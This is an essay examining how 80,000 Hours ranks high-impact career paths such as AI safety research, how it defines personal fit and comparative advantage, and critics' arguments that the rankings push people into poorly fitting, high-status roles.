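# 80,000 Hours' Priority Paths and Personal Fit in AI Safety Careers

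## How 80,000 Hours ranks careers and defines personal fit

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free advice to people who want to do good with their careers. Its name refers to the rough number of hours in a working life. It considers itself part of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and then do it, though it writes for a wider public. According to its *Why read this guide?*, it has more than 50 staff, over 10 million people have read its advice, and over 3,000 of them have reported changing career path as a result.

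In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours describes its audience as English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45, who are unusually able and open to thinking about doing good impartially and with regard to scale. It also counts the language models these people consult as part of its audience. It calls itself cause-neutral, meaning it would switch to other problems if it came to think them more pressing. For now it focuses on risks from advanced AI: systems that seek power for themselves, extreme concentration of power in human hands, and biological threats that AI makes worse.

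80,000 Hours presents much of its advice as a list. For years it published a ranking of "priority paths", lines of work in which it thought the right person could do an especially large amount of good. Its newer pages use the terms "top" or "highest-impact" career paths. Each path is a kind of role aimed at a kind of problem. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, for example, describes a path in which scientists and engineers look for ways to stop AI systems from behaving dangerously, some by experimenting on existing models and others by reasoning mathematically about future ones. People in AI governance develop policies that could reduce the risks of AI, or implement them from inside governments and companies.

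80,000 Hours' *Which career paths are highest-impact?*, an undated social-media thread about an update to the top ten, describes how it ranks careers. Staff list the most pressing global problems and identify the bottlenecks to progress on them. They then look for paths that could help with those bottlenecks and that at least 30 people could follow, and rank them by impact, "assuming constant personal fit". The ranking therefore compares paths for someone equally suited to all of them. Few people are, so the other half of the advice concerns personal fit.

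### Personal fit as a ratio

80,000 Hours gives its exact definition of personal fit in a footnote to *Personal fit*, an article it stopped updating in 2023. A person's fit with a job is how productive they would be in it over the long term, divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. A fit of 2 means the person would be twice as productive as that average.

The 2026 career guide defines fit more loosely. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* describes it first as the chance of succeeding in a job compared with average, and elsewhere as how well someone expects to perform compared with the typical person in the field, "if you work at it". The comparison group has shifted from the people likely to take a particular job to the people in a field, and for a sought-after research post the first group may be a good deal stronger. The chance of success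 also differs from productivity, especially in steadier jobs. The two nearly coincide in fields where a few large successes make up most of the total output, because expected output there is roughly the value of a large success times its probability, so doubling the probability roughly doubles expected output.

Both versions lead to the same formula:

total impact = average impact of the path × personal fit

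Average impact here means the good that a typical person in the path does. On the older definition, the formula is nearly true by definition, since multiplying an average by a person's ratio to that average gives that person's own figure. It works only if both averages refer to the same people and the good someone does rises in proportion to their productivity. The formula is useful because it separates two questions. An advisory organisation can study what a path achieves for a typical entrant, while the reader is better placed to find out how well they would perform. The older article applies the same multiplication to career capital, meaning the skills, connections, credentials and savings that help a person have more impact later.

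Suppose that one path has an average impact of 10, in arbitrary units, and that a certain person's fit with it is 0.5. A second path has an average impact of 6, and the same person's fit with it is 1.5. The first yields 10 × 0.5 = 5 and the second 6 × 1.5 = 9, so this person does nearly twice as much good in the lower-ranked path. In general the lower-ranked path wins whenever

fit in the lower path ÷ fit in the higher path > average of the higher path ÷ average of the lower path

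In the example, the ratio of fits is 3 and the ratio of averages is about 1.67. The person would not need to be above average in the second path, since any fit over 0.83 would be enough. 80,000 Hours illustrates the same threshold with someone who would be average in one option and in the top 30% in another. If the top 30% produce twice as much as average, the second option could be the better choice even when the first option's average impact is up to twice as high.

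The inequality also shows when fit stops being decisive. 80,000 Hours' *Which careers help the most people?*, another chapter of the 2026 guide, suggests that a reader might find some paths more than ten times better than others. To overturn a tenfold gap, a person would need ten times the fit, and few people could be confident of that in advance. When two averages are within a factor of two, much more ordinary differences in fit reverse the order. This reasoning underlies the organisation's standard advice, which 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* repeated in June 2026, to start with a broad list of high-impact options and then choose among them by personal fit. The first step removes options whose averages are too low for any plausible fit to make up for. The remaining paths are closer together, or at least harder to tell apart, so fit can largely determine the choice.

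So an organisation can hold fit fixed in its ranking and still tell people to choose by fit. The ranking orders careers by only one of the two numbers being multiplied, so it directly gives the best choice only to a reader who fits every career equally well. Readers with different abilities should often choose different careers from the same list. In *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research*, posted on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, an incoming member of staff wrote that readers should use the organisation's work to find their own best career rather than "the" best careers. 80,000 Hours takes the same view in its pages on particular paths. It writes that AI safety technical research may be the best option for someone well suited to it, and that anyone who would be a better fit elsewhere should probably go elsewhere.

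### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives what a person would achieve once in a job but leaves out their chance of getting it. That chance is often small, and 80,000 Hours called its original ten priority paths "extremely competitive" when it introduced them to the EA Forum. Suppose that someone would produce 12 in such a path, has a one in four chance of entering it, and would otherwise fall back on work worth 5. The attempt is worth 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 5 = 6.75, less than a certain 9 in another path. But if the job worth 9 would still be available after a rejection, the attempt is worth 9.75 and they should make it. Low odds therefore matter much more when trying requires years of training that close off the alternative than when it requires only an application. The 2026 guide treats "would I get it?" as one of the most important questions for a reader who has narrowed their options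 to jobs on pressing problems. It also recommends applying to many jobs as an experiment, because employers are usually the best judges of who will do well.

The formula also does not compare a person's work with what would have happened otherwise. EA Forum contributors define replaceability as how much a role's impact would change if the next most likely candidate held it. In the usual example, from 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd, a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations seems to save 100 lives, but another surgeon would probably have taken the post and saved many of the same patients. If an employer hires the person above who produces 9 in the second path, and the runner-up would have produced 7, the employer gains only 2. If the post would otherwise have stayed empty, the gain is the full 9. A runner-up who isn't hired is free to do something useful elsewhere, and 80,000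 Hours' *Doing good together* argues that people in a coordinated community should count that benefit too.

These effects are hard to observe, so Todd concluded in 2015 that the typical size of the correction is highly uncertain. In his 80,000 Hours article *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, he apologised that the organisation had at times suggested in its early days that a person's direct impact is typically near zero once one allows for a replacement. He worried that this had discouraged people from taking jobs at high-impact organisations. His practical advice again concerns personal fit, because someone with a strong fit is harder to replace.

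Because fit is measured relative to the average of a comparison group, it falls when that group improves, even if the person has not changed. Someone who would produce 12 has a fit of 1.2 where the average is 10. If stronger applicants raise the average to 15, that person's fit drops to 0.8, but their output is still 0.8 × 15 = 12. A reader who multiplies the new fit of 0.8 by the old average of 10 from a list gets 8, and may give up on the path too soon. Conversely, someone who measures their fit against the general population and multiplies it by the average of an elite field will overestimate their output. A stronger pool doesn't change a person's own output, though it can lower the value of hiring them because the runner-up is better.

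### Comparative advantage

Fit and average impact together describe a person who chooses alone. Comparative advantage is the role in which a person adds most to a group's total, given what the others could do instead. Imagine a small organisation that needs one researcher and one operations manager, and has two candidates, Ana and Ben, who would produce the following:

| Person | Research | Operations |
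|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 |
| Ben | 9 | 3 |

Ana is better than Ben at both jobs, and she would produce more in research than in operations. If she does research and Ben does operations, they produce 10 + 3 = 13 units. If they swap, they produce 8 + 9 = 17, because Ana produces 2 fewer units but Ben produces 6 more. Her comparative advantage is therefore in operations and his is in research, even though she is the better researcher.

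The answer depends on the number of openings and on whether the other person will adjust. If the organisation had room for two researchers and could do without an operations manager, both should do research, for a total of 19. If Ben will only do operations, Ana should take research.

Todd set out these conditions in August 2018 in 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*. His example shows that comparative advantage can point to the job with the lower personal fit. Carlie would produce 2 units in research and 7 in outreach, and Dave would produce 1 and 4, with one useful post of each kind. Dave is half as productive as Carlie in research and four-sevenths as productive in outreach, so outreach is the better fit for him. But the pair produce more with Dave in research and Carlie in outreach, a total of 8 units rather than 6. Todd had faced a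 similar choice when he and a colleague, Matt, were considering whether to run 80,000 Hours or to earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. They judged that Todd would run the organisation better and that Matt could earn more, which helped them decide who did which.

To work out their comparative advantage properly, people would need to know how well everyone else in the community would do in every relevant role, and most people know far less than that. Todd therefore suggested starting with the option that looks best on impact and fit alone, and switching only on evidence, for example after asking a hiring manager how good the other candidates are and what those candidates would do if they were turned down. He also warned that people pick the wrong comparison group. Some analytical people assume they belong in research and forget how many others in effective altruism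 are analytical too. Others compare themselves with unusually gifted friends and dismiss a skill that is still rare in the wider community.

*Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, an EA Forum post, is more sceptical. Its author accepts the reasoning for two friends who are the only candidates for two single openings, but considers that situation rare and thinks the theory misleads people more often than it helps them. This seems right for a stranger applying to a large field, who doesn't know the other applicants' options and can't expect them to adjust. But people in a small team can ask each other, so the calculation for Ana and Ben takes only a few minutes.

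## The case for publishing a ranking

80,000 Hours justifies its ranking by arguing, on its strategy page, that careers differ hugely in impact and that existing advice rarely compares them on that basis. People who want to do good therefore choose careers without the comparison that matters most to them, and many achieve far less than they could. Because work takes up so much of a person's life, improving this one decision could be worth a great deal. Once the comparison is published, each extra reader costs the website almost nothing.

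One reason to expect large differences is that some problems attract far more people than others. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people work on the gravest risks from advanced AI, compared with millions on conventional social issues. If two problems are about equally large and hard, an extra person will usually achieve more on the one with fewer people, because more of the easy and valuable work is still undone.

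A list can also introduce people to options they would never have considered. In notes to its December 2018 annual review, 80,000 Hours describes Carina Prunkl, who had an Oxford doctorate in the philosophy of quantum mechanics and planned an academic career in the philosophy of physics. She learned about AI governance from the organisation's research, and after a session with one of its advisers she joined a research programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to work on it. If she had only been advised to do what suited her best, she would probably have stayed in the philosophy of physics.

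### A few people in particular roles

80,000 Hours staff also thought the organisation would do more good by concentrating on the most pressing skill shortages in the most pressing problems than by offering broad advice on doing good to a large share of graduates, even though this meant helping fewer people. They explained this in late 2018, in reply to an EA Forum contributor who complained that the organisation's advice served most readers badly. They thought a small number of people in key roles would make the most difference to these problems, and that the organisation could more easily bring about and track a few large career changes than many small ones.

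Staff also argued that nobody else was doing this narrower work, whereas plenty of general career advice already existed. The critic replied that good general advice was scarce too, because most of it was terrible. Staff agreed that most of it was poor, and said this was one reason they had founded 80,000 Hours. But they believed people lost more impact by picking the wrong problem than by misunderstanding how to get a given job. They had also tried reviewing a broader range of careers, including web design, executive search and the allied health professions. These reviews took a long time to write and drew little attention, and staff knew of nobody who had changed plans because of them.

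The scoring system 80,000 Hours used at the time shows how much more it valued the narrow route. According to the 2018 notes, staff rated each career change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 by how much good it would add, allowing for the chance that the person would have made the change anyway. A rating of 1 was meant to match one more typical person pledging part of their income through the charity Giving What We Can. Someone who moved into a promising position in a priority path, largely because of 80,000 Hours, received 100. On those numbers, one such move justifies as much effort as a hundred changes rated 1. A rating of 10 often went to someone with about a 10% chance of reaching a position worth 100, so an unlikely but valuable move could score higher than a certain but modest one.

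These ratings can't prove that the priority paths are better, because staff partly assumed this when assigning them. For the most valuable changes, staff asked donors and organisations in the field to estimate the gain. In the 2018 discussion, a staff member rated a software engineer who began giving away $60,000 a year because of 80,000 Hours. If the money went to a fund for improving the long-term future, the change would score about 10 and rank among the top 150 the organisation had ever recorded. If it went to global health or animal welfare, the score would be about 1. The engineer's skill and sacrifice are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from where the money goes. The conversion rates came from a survey of leaders in effective altruism, whose median answers implied that the long-term fund was about 16 times as cost-effective as the animal welfare fund and 32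 times as cost-effective as the global health fund. Readers who disagree with those leaders about future generations or animals could reasonably rank the paths differently.

### Do people give fit too much weight?

Some people in effective altruism go further than 80,000 Hours and argue that its readers rely too much on fit. One organiser of community groups claimed on the EA Forum that a person's best available career within effective altruism would do at least ten times as much good as their median one. The organiser also thought that over half of the movement's members could increase their expected impact several times over by thinking harder about what to work on.

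The argument is that the effects of career decisions multiply. Someone picks a problem, then a part of it, an approach and an organisation. If the best choice at each of three steps is ten times as good as the worst, a person who gets all three right does 1,000 times as much good as one who gets all three wrong. A factor near zero can also cancel the rest, as when a researcher does excellent work on a method that will arrive too late to be used. The writer admitted that nobody can accurately measure the impact of a whole career, and offered the factor of ten as a cautious lower bound.

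The writer drew two conclusions about fit from this. First, people confuse their fit for a role with their fit for a problem. Someone who says "AI safety matters most, but I'm not technical, so I'll work on something else" has ruled out policy, operations, advocacy, fundraising and fieldbuilding (recruiting, training and supporting the people who do the direct work) without looking at any of them. Second, people overestimate how hard it is to change fields. Many areas that effective altruists favour are young enough for a newcomer to reach the frontier fairly quickly. The writer therefore suggested ranking options without considering fit, then ruling some out for poor fit, but acknowledged that more experienced career advisers disagreed.

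The point about roles is convincing, but the multiplication doesn't show that fit is overrated, since fit is one of the factors being multiplied. That conclusion also requires that problems differ by more than fit does. The writer supported this mainly by arguing that large moral and empirical questions, such as how many people will live in the future, could change the value of a problem by orders of magnitude. The argument also gives limited support to a published list. The writer used "path" to mean a very specific sequence of issues, employers and roles, and warned readers against assuming they had finished thinking once they picked something 80,000 Hours recommends.

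A commenter objected that not everyone can be in the top part of a distribution. The best jobs may already be taken, and a charity that does enormous good may not be hiring. The commenter added that an altruist should want the most suitable person in each important role, whether or not that person is them. The writer replied that people should compare their options with one another, not with other people's careers, and that the number of valuable roles isn't fixed because people can create new ones. This answers the worry about scarcity for someone who can start a project or find a neglected niche, but it is less helpful to someone who wants one of the few existing research posts.

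Brewer's *Two views on impact* describes the remaining disagreement. One view is that people should narrow their choice to causes that look good from an impartial standpoint, then follow fit, excitement and any outstanding opportunities. The other is that they should keep choosing by expected value, even if that leads to less interesting work. Brewer sketches arguments for both and remains unsure. The answer depends largely on how much people differ in performance and how much of that difference anyone can predict.

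### How much people differ, and how well anyone can predict it

80,000 Hours takes its main figure on differences in performance from a study of leaders across a range of fields. As 80,000 Hours quotes it, the top 10% of contributors produced around half of all contributions, the bottom half produced about 15%, and the most productive person was usually about 100 times as prolific as the least. Dividing each group's share of output by its share of people gives its average fit, meaning output relative to the mean, which is 50 ÷ 10 = 5 for the top tenth and 15 ÷ 50 = 0.3 for the bottom half. Someone who would be in the top tenth of one field and the bottom half of another could therefore do more good in the first, even if the second had 16 times the average impact.

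The study covered leaders, not ordinary workforces, so output in most jobs is probably less unequal. 80,000 Hours surveyed research on more typical jobs and concluded that the best workers in almost any field produce significantly more than the typical worker. It found that the gap grows with the complexity of the work and is especially noticeable in research, software engineering and entrepreneurship. AI safety research combines the first two, so the skewed figures may apply to it better than to steadier work in government or operations.

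Large gaps in results can also come from much smaller gaps in ability. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that among companies funded by the startup investor Y Combinator, the top 0.5% account for more than two-thirds of the total market value. Among successful bestselling authors, the top 1% stay on the New York Times list more than 25 times as long as the median author in the group. A reader pointed out that such an author probably isn't 25 times as talented, only a little better in a market where the winner takes most of the sales. Scientific citations work similarly, since researchers tend to cite the same paper even when the next best is nearly as good. In 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), Todd writes that differences in performance can be very important, and that people often either fail to appreciate them or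 oversell them.

Someone choosing a career can use only the part of these differences they can predict, and that part is small. 80,000 Hours lists how well employers' selection methods correlate with later job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Structured interviews have the highest correlation, at 0.42, followed by job knowledge tests at 0.40. The correlation is 0.33 for short work samples and 0.24 for matching a person's interests to the job. It is 0.19 for unstructured interviews, the method closest to going with one's gut, and 0.07 for years of experience.

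The older article by 80,000 Hours gave correlations of 0.5 to 0.65 for the best predictors, citing a 2016 analysis. Employers see only how the people they hired perform, which hides part of the relationship, so researchers adjust the correlations upwards. The lower figures come from a 2022 reanalysis by Paul Sackett and colleagues, who argued that earlier researchers had adjusted too much. The share of variation in performance that a predictor explains is the square of its correlation, so the best method, at 0.42, now explains about 18%, while the older range implied between 25% and 42%. The 0.42 figure covers only the first couple of years in a job, and predictions over a whole career are probably worse. But the studies looked at applicants, who had already chosen jobs they thought they could do, so the same methods should predict better across the whole population.

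Skewed performance makes fit more important, but poor prediction makes a person's early estimate of their fit less useful. As a rough calculation, suppose output follows a lognormal distribution (a common skewed shape) in which the top 10% produce half of the total, and the best test correlates at 0.42 with the logarithm of output. Someone who scores better than about 84% of applicants for one path and only 16% for another should then expect a fit of about 1.5 in the first and 0.5 in the second, a ratio of three. The ratio would be 13 if the tests predicted output perfectly, and about 1.7 if the correlation over a whole career were only 0.2.

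Early evidence about fit can reverse a twofold gap between the averages of two paths, but rarely a tenfold one. This supports ranking, because a beginner who knows little about their future performance has more reason to rely on the average. But that works only if the estimate of the average is better than the guess about fit. Researchers have tested hiring methods in hundreds of studies over a century, but rankings of career paths have no comparable record of predictions checked against results. A claim that one path is ten times as good as another therefore deserves some of the same discounting as a promising interview score.

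When both numbers are uncertain, a person can learn more before committing. 80,000 Hours recommends a series of tests, starting with the quickest. The person first spends 2–5 hours reading about the work and asking language models what it is like. They then have a two-hour conversation with someone in the field and another with a friend who can give an outside view, followed by about 20 hours of talking to three more practitioners and reading a book or two. These steps take less than 30 hours in total, and the person completes them before trying a project of one to four weeks, and then an internship or degree lasting between two months and two years. They revise their ranking of options after each step, and stop when their best guess no longer changes or they have used up the time they set aside.

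A published ranking is most useful here as an order in which to test career paths. Finding a good fit in a path with high average impact is worth a lot, and ruling out a path takes only a few evenings. 80,000 Hours warns people against ruling themselves out after a few early failures, because even experienced employers often misjudge who will do well.

### Strikers and midfielders

A ranking also affects how many people train for each kind of work. In a 2019 thread on the EA Forum, one participant compared effective altruism to a football team, and argued that a team of star strikers and aspiring star strikers will underperform because midfielders and defenders make the goals possible. Similarly, specialists in extreme biological risks depend on people who test birds in Vietnam for flu and people who plan spare capacity in regional hospitals.

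Another participant accepted that a team needs midfielders but thought most players should train as strikers. Suppose the benefit of extra skill diminishes more slowly for strikers than for midfielders, and nobody knows at the start who has talent. A manager might then tell 80% of the players to train as strikers and 20% as midfielders. The team's midfielders would be slightly worse because they came from a smaller pool, but its best strikers would be better, which would matter more. When the manager picked the team, many dedicated strikers would lose their places to people who had trained as midfielders.

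The argument works only if skill matters much more in one position than in the other. Suppose 100 players have normally distributed talent, and the team has one place for a striker and one for a midfielder. Training 80 players as strikers and 20 as midfielders, instead of 50 as each, raises the expected talent of the best striker by about 0.18 standard deviations and lowers that of the best midfielder by about 0.38. The uneven split is therefore better only if a given improvement in the striker is worth more than twice as much as the same improvement in the midfielder. That could easily be true in work as skewed as research, at least for the team as a whole.

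The first reply in the thread was that aspiring strikers tend to have different temperaments from aspiring midfielders, so a squad recruited this way might not play well together. The model also leaves out the loss when players train as strikers and never get a place. The team loses little if they can move to midfield after a season, but a researcher who has spent five years on a doctorate has much more to lose.

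## The case that rankings push people into poorly fitting roles

80,000 Hours tells readers to choose among its listed careers by fit, but few readers decide alone. Their friends, local group organisers and prospective employers in effective altruism have often seen the same list, and some critics think these people's opinions end up mattering more than the written advice. Their argument has four steps:

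1. By publishing a list of top careers, 80,000 Hours marks some careers as approved and leaves the rest looking second-rate.
2. People in effective altruism then respect each other partly according to whether their careers are on the list.
3. To earn that respect, some people enter listed careers, or keep applying for them, when they would do more good elsewhere.
4. Because the work suits them badly, they improve more slowly and achieve less. The loss builds up over years, and nobody can see the career they would otherwise have had.

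Almost all the evidence that rankings push people into poorly fitting roles is testimony from people who chose to comment on the EA Forum. Their comments can show that some people feel this pressure but not how many, and people with a grievance have more reason to write.

The argument also requires that people do less good in the higher-ranked path, not just that they fit it less well. Suppose someone would produce 5 units of good in a higher-ranked path and 9 in a lower-ranked one, but their friends would respect them more for choosing the higher one. If they value that respect as much as 2 units, they still choose the lower path. If they value it as much as 5, they choose the higher one and the world loses 4 units. But when the higher path's average impact is high enough to outweigh a worse fit, a person is right to follow the list. So someone who says they suited their old field better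 hasn't shown that the list misled them.

### Demoralisation and backup plans

Along with the status argument, forum contributors often complain that the list demoralises people who can't get into the careers on it, and that 80,000 Hours offers too little help to people whose first plan fails. Those complaints are about people who don't get in, while the status argument also covers people who do get in but would have done better elsewhere.

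The contributor who criticised 80,000 Hours' advice in late 2018 was mainly concerned that it demoralised readers and neglected backup plans. Many of the critic's friends said that reading the site usually left them demoralised, alienated and hopeless. The critic expected most people who followed the advice to end up on their backup plan, because the recommended careers were so competitive. Most people would also need a good backup before they felt able to take the risk, the critic argued, but the site had almost no concrete advice on making one.

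Staff apologised, but said they had also heard from readers who became more motivated and ambitious. When another commenter claimed that a huge fraction of newcomers came away demoralised, staff replied that they didn't have enough evidence to conclude that. On backup plans, they pointed to their planning tool, which asked users for a less competitive Plan B and for a Plan Z in case a lot went wrong. One suggested Plan Z was to move back in with parents and work at last summer's deli. The critic answered that many people don't have such resources and that the deli might not hire them. Staff doubted that effective altruists most needed advice on getting a job at a deli, and suspected that the real problem was the site's tone or the comparisons it implied. If so, better backup plans would help only partly, because readers could still feel that their second choice was less valuable.

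It can be hard to tell whether someone aimed at the wrong jobs. *My mistakes on the path to impact* describes how one person applied for about seven research and grantmaking roles in 2018, mostly at effective altruist organisations. They reached the last stage for four of the roles but got none of them. In January 2020 they started as a data analyst in the UK Civil Service, where they were very happy, and they won a promotion that November. Critics could cite this as a case of someone chasing approved jobs while a better fit was available. But the employers who took them to the last stage evidently saw some fit, so applying was probably reasonable.

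### From ranking careers to ranking people

In 2019, another applicant's account of a long, failed job search started a wider discussion on the forum. The applicant felt that a job at a major effective altruist organisation would mean they had "made it", while their other good options felt like years of preparation for contributing later.

The incoming staff member who told readers to find their own best career was responding to these complaints. The staff member wrote that people often imagine a single list of all careers ranked by impact, and think they deserve more respect the higher their own career ranks. The staff member admitted to often thinking this way too, but considered it a mistake. People's impacts depend on one another, so it makes little sense to ask whether the agronomist Norman Borlaug or his mother did more good. Such a list would also include many careers that a given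 reader can't enter, and it is hard to see why people should deserve less respect for having fewer options. The staff member advised readers to rank the careers open to them instead, and aim for the top of that list.

The staff member also warned against reading much into a career's absence from the 80,000 Hours site. Its small team knew effective altruist organisations best, so it was more likely to feature jobs there than better jobs it had never investigated.

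These are good reasons not to judge people by their careers, but they don't remove the incentive to choose an approved one. Another contributor explained in 2019 that organisers of local groups want a quick way to tell how committed someone is, and wanting to work at an effective altruist organisation is an easy sign. Members can therefore gain invitations and introductions by announcing such a plan, whereas starting an economics doctorate might leave organisers unsure of them. This can happen even if everyone is right about which career does more good. The contributor didn't know how strong the effect was, and thought technical AI safety was largely unaffected because machine learning doctorates and jobs at leading AI laboratories already carried plenty of status. But that status can also draw people into AI who would do better elsewhere.

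Also in 2019, a commenter wrote that 80,000 Hours' nine priority paths were among the most competitive careers in the world, and that 99% of people had little or no chance in them. The commenter had stopped expecting the organisation to tell them how to have an impact, which left them happier and less anxious about status. They recommended looking for easier versions of the listed careers. For example, someone who will never join the US cabinet might still bring attention to AI policy as a congressional staffer.

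Brenton Mayer of 80,000 Hours replied that the paths were broader than they looked. Staff counted graduate school as part of the AI policy path, along with 161 jobs then on the organisation's job board and many unlisted ones, such as congressional staffer. But Mayer conceded that "there's something in the concreteness of a list of top options" that draws people in particularly strongly, and that staff had no great answer to this. A broader path is easier to enter, which should reduce demoralisation. But it could make the status problem worse, because someone can spend years in graduate school with other people's approval before finding out how well they do the actual work. The commenter later republished the comment as a post, and thought frustration about careers had fallen a good deal in the previous 18 months, partly because 80,000 Hours and others had begun to write for a wider audience.

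People who want approval may also mislead their advisers. In 2020 a former organiser of local groups reported that someone who wanted career coaching had "read between the lines and pretended to be super interested in AI". This is a single secondhand case, but an adviser can hardly judge someone's fit without knowing what they care about. The organiser had also felt that their own 80,000 Hours adviser was pushing them towards AI. A member of the advising team replied that the team had once been too prescriptive and had tried to correct this. She added that she could help people more in areas she knew well, and that this might look like a preference for those areas.

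Staff have found signs that readers rely too heavily on prominent recommendations. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* reports that by 2017 some engaged readers were focusing on careers such as consulting and technology entrepreneurship. Staff had put both at the top of a ranking on the site, but thought they were rarely the best start for someone concerned with the organisation's top problems. Staff also met a magician who had a realistic chance of a national television show but was considering consulting, partly because of 80,000 Hours' articles. They thought the magician could build career capital better through magic.

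A similar misunderstanding arose over AI. In early 2020 Mayer informally polled several highly engaged members of effective altruism, who thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers 2–5 times more highly, relative to other work on the long-term future, than its staff did. A reader who overestimates a path's relative average threefold will accept a third of the relative fit they should require. This mistake about the organisation's views needn't involve status, but it could push people in the same direction. Staff decided against publishing a post saying that most effective altruists should not work on AI, because an earlier post about earning to give had put readers off that option more than intended.

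### Changing the list

In October 2022 Arden Koehler, who had written the 2019 post about personal lists and now worked at 80,000 Hours, asked forum users how the organisation had influenced effective altruism. Koehler said this wasn't meant to be a rigorous survey. One respondent praised the career guide but worried that social dynamics were pushing some people out of careers where they would have had more impact. Koehler asked whether more emphasis on personal fit would mostly solve this. The respondent doubted it, saying that about 90% of the guide already seemed to be about fit but readers glossed over it. They blamed the "top recommended career paths" and suggested removing that part of the site. They admitted that this would disappoint some readers, might reduce the site's reach, and could do more harm than good.

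Another respondent considered the ranking one of the most valuable things 80,000 Hours offered, but said the site could instead list "particularly promising pathways" in no order and tell readers in the opening paragraphs to choose among them largely by fit. They also suggested a questionnaire that would ask about a reader's strengths, beliefs and right to work in different countries, then suggest a few careers to consider. 80,000 Hours had tried a simpler quiz, but had taken it down by 2020 because it often gave unhelpful results. One critic complained that the quiz kept recommending the British civil service without asking whether they were British.

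An unordered list would reduce the difference in status between first place and tenth, but not between listed and unlisted paths. It would also withhold useful information whenever one listed path has a much higher average than another. 80,000 Hours staff made a similar point about global problems in 2020, writing that if they didn't rank the problems, they would lose one of the most informative parts of their advice.

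A more radical change would be to stop comparing careers. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous contributors answer*, a collection of interviews with people whose work its staff admired, one interviewee complained about the belief that only about ten careers were legitimate for effective altruists. The interviewee would start with a project, such as making sure that people build and use AI safely, and ask what kinds of workers it needs, which might include managers, writers, security specialists and people in government as well as researchers. People could then develop whichever of these skills they might be great at. Even so, the interviewee thought that anyone who could plausibly do technical AI safety research well should do it.

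A co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell has developed this idea further in terms of aptitudes, which are skills that someone can build in many different jobs and later apply to several problems. Examples include running organisations, advancing within a government, researching difficult questions and explaining ideas to a particular audience. A person picks a promising aptitude, practises it in whatever suitable job they can get, and looks for signs of progress. Someone learning to run organisations would consider their promotions and whether impressive colleagues would recommend them enthusiastically. A communicator should have a fairly good idea of their prospects within two or three years. The co-founder guessed that an excellent fit for independent research would show after about a year of full-time work, or two to three years at one day a week.

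Someone who follows this approach can learn about their fit even if no job is open on their preferred path, and doesn't need a job at an approved organisation to know they are doing well. The co-founder acknowledged that it wouldn't make such jobs easier to get, and advised people to use several ways of thinking about careers. One commenter said the proposal had led them to think they could carry on much as normal while developing a useful skill, which they later decided was a bad plan. They thought that if many people did the same, nobody was likely to solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. People who start from aptitudes can therefore make the opposite mistake of building skills they are good at without ever applying them to the problem.

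### Do people notice advice that doesn't suit them?

*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours, discusses the risk that fieldbuilders might encourage someone to do something less valuable than their other options, or put them off with unsuitable advice. The most capable people may be easiest to put off, since they often have high standards and good alternatives. But 80,000 Hours considers these outcomes much rarer than good ones. It says that fieldbuilding mostly prompts people to think more carefully about their careers, and that "people tend to notice when advice doesn't suit them", so they are more likely to follow the good suggestions.

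Some people do notice. A student who commented on the essay *Effective Altruism and Meaning in Life* got "hyped up about AI safety" because of its top ranking, but only briefly, one summer. Others were never swayed by the list. One forum contributor met several newcomers who had cared about climate change or gender equality before they discovered effective altruism, and who concluded that they were already on their best path because their motivation gave them excellent personal fit. The contributor thought many had overestimated their fit and underestimated how much careers differ.

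But people can notice a poor fit and take the job anyway. One of the anonymous interviewees had made some of their worst career decisions after careful analysis, which included considering their comparative advantage. They had sensed that one big decision would make them unhappy, but couldn't say why. The interviewee accused 80,000 Hours of providing tools that made this mistake more likely, though not of telling people to ignore such feelings. People who expect to lose their friends' respect if they turn a job down have another reason to override their doubts.

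Sometimes nobody knows enough to notice that a role is a poor fit. In early 2018 experts told 80,000 Hours that people should pursue technical AI safety research only if they could get into one of the world's top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. Staff later settled on the top ten, but remained unsure. By then some people they had advised in 2017 were already following the older, less demanding recommendation. 80,000 Hours considered this a fairly mild mistake, because machine learning graduates also had good options in AI policy, engineering and earning to give.

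People who do reasonably well in a job that suits them badly may have the least reason to notice the poor fit. A former funder of 80,000 Hours illustrated this with an invented character, Bob, who switches to AI because he believes effective altruists consider it more important. His new job fits him worse than his old one, but it is well paid and interesting. He sees little reason to reconsider, even though he can't say how his work improves things. The funder had met many more people like Bob in recent years, but warned that their social circle might be unrepresentative. Bob might still be doing more good than before if the average impact of his new path is high enough, but he can't tell whether he is.

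80,000 Hours' own review describes a group who seem to have chosen roles that fit them less well. Most participants in the Pathfinder Fellowship, which helps people build university AI safety groups, have gone on to pursue research, although their experience suited them to fieldbuilding. 80,000 Hours notes that research or a job with a senator may sound better at a party than helping to organise a fellowship. Clay (2025) similarly argued in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* that because most training programmes are for researchers, they create a status feedback loop. But 80,000 Hours is recommending the less prestigious work here, so its current advice can't be the whole source of the pressure towards prestigious roles.

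The best figures on harm come from one of 80,000 Hours' user surveys. About half of respondents (1,021 people) said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, and 26 (1%) said it had reduced their impact. The complaints included demoralisation and poorly fitting career choices. Most respondents probably hadn't changed jobs because of 80,000 Hours, so it is fairer to compare the 26 with the 266 who reported both more impact and a more than 30% chance that 80,000 Hours had caused them to take a new job or graduate course. That is about one complaint for every ten such changes. Even this may understate the harm, since people who gave up on effective altruism are less likely to answer the survey and people like Bob wouldn't report any harm.

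Koehler acknowledged in 2024 that 80,000 Hours might not emphasize personal fit enough. Because staff present fit as one consideration among several, Koehler thought readers could reasonably conclude that the organization encourages "too much trading off of personal fit, at least for some people".

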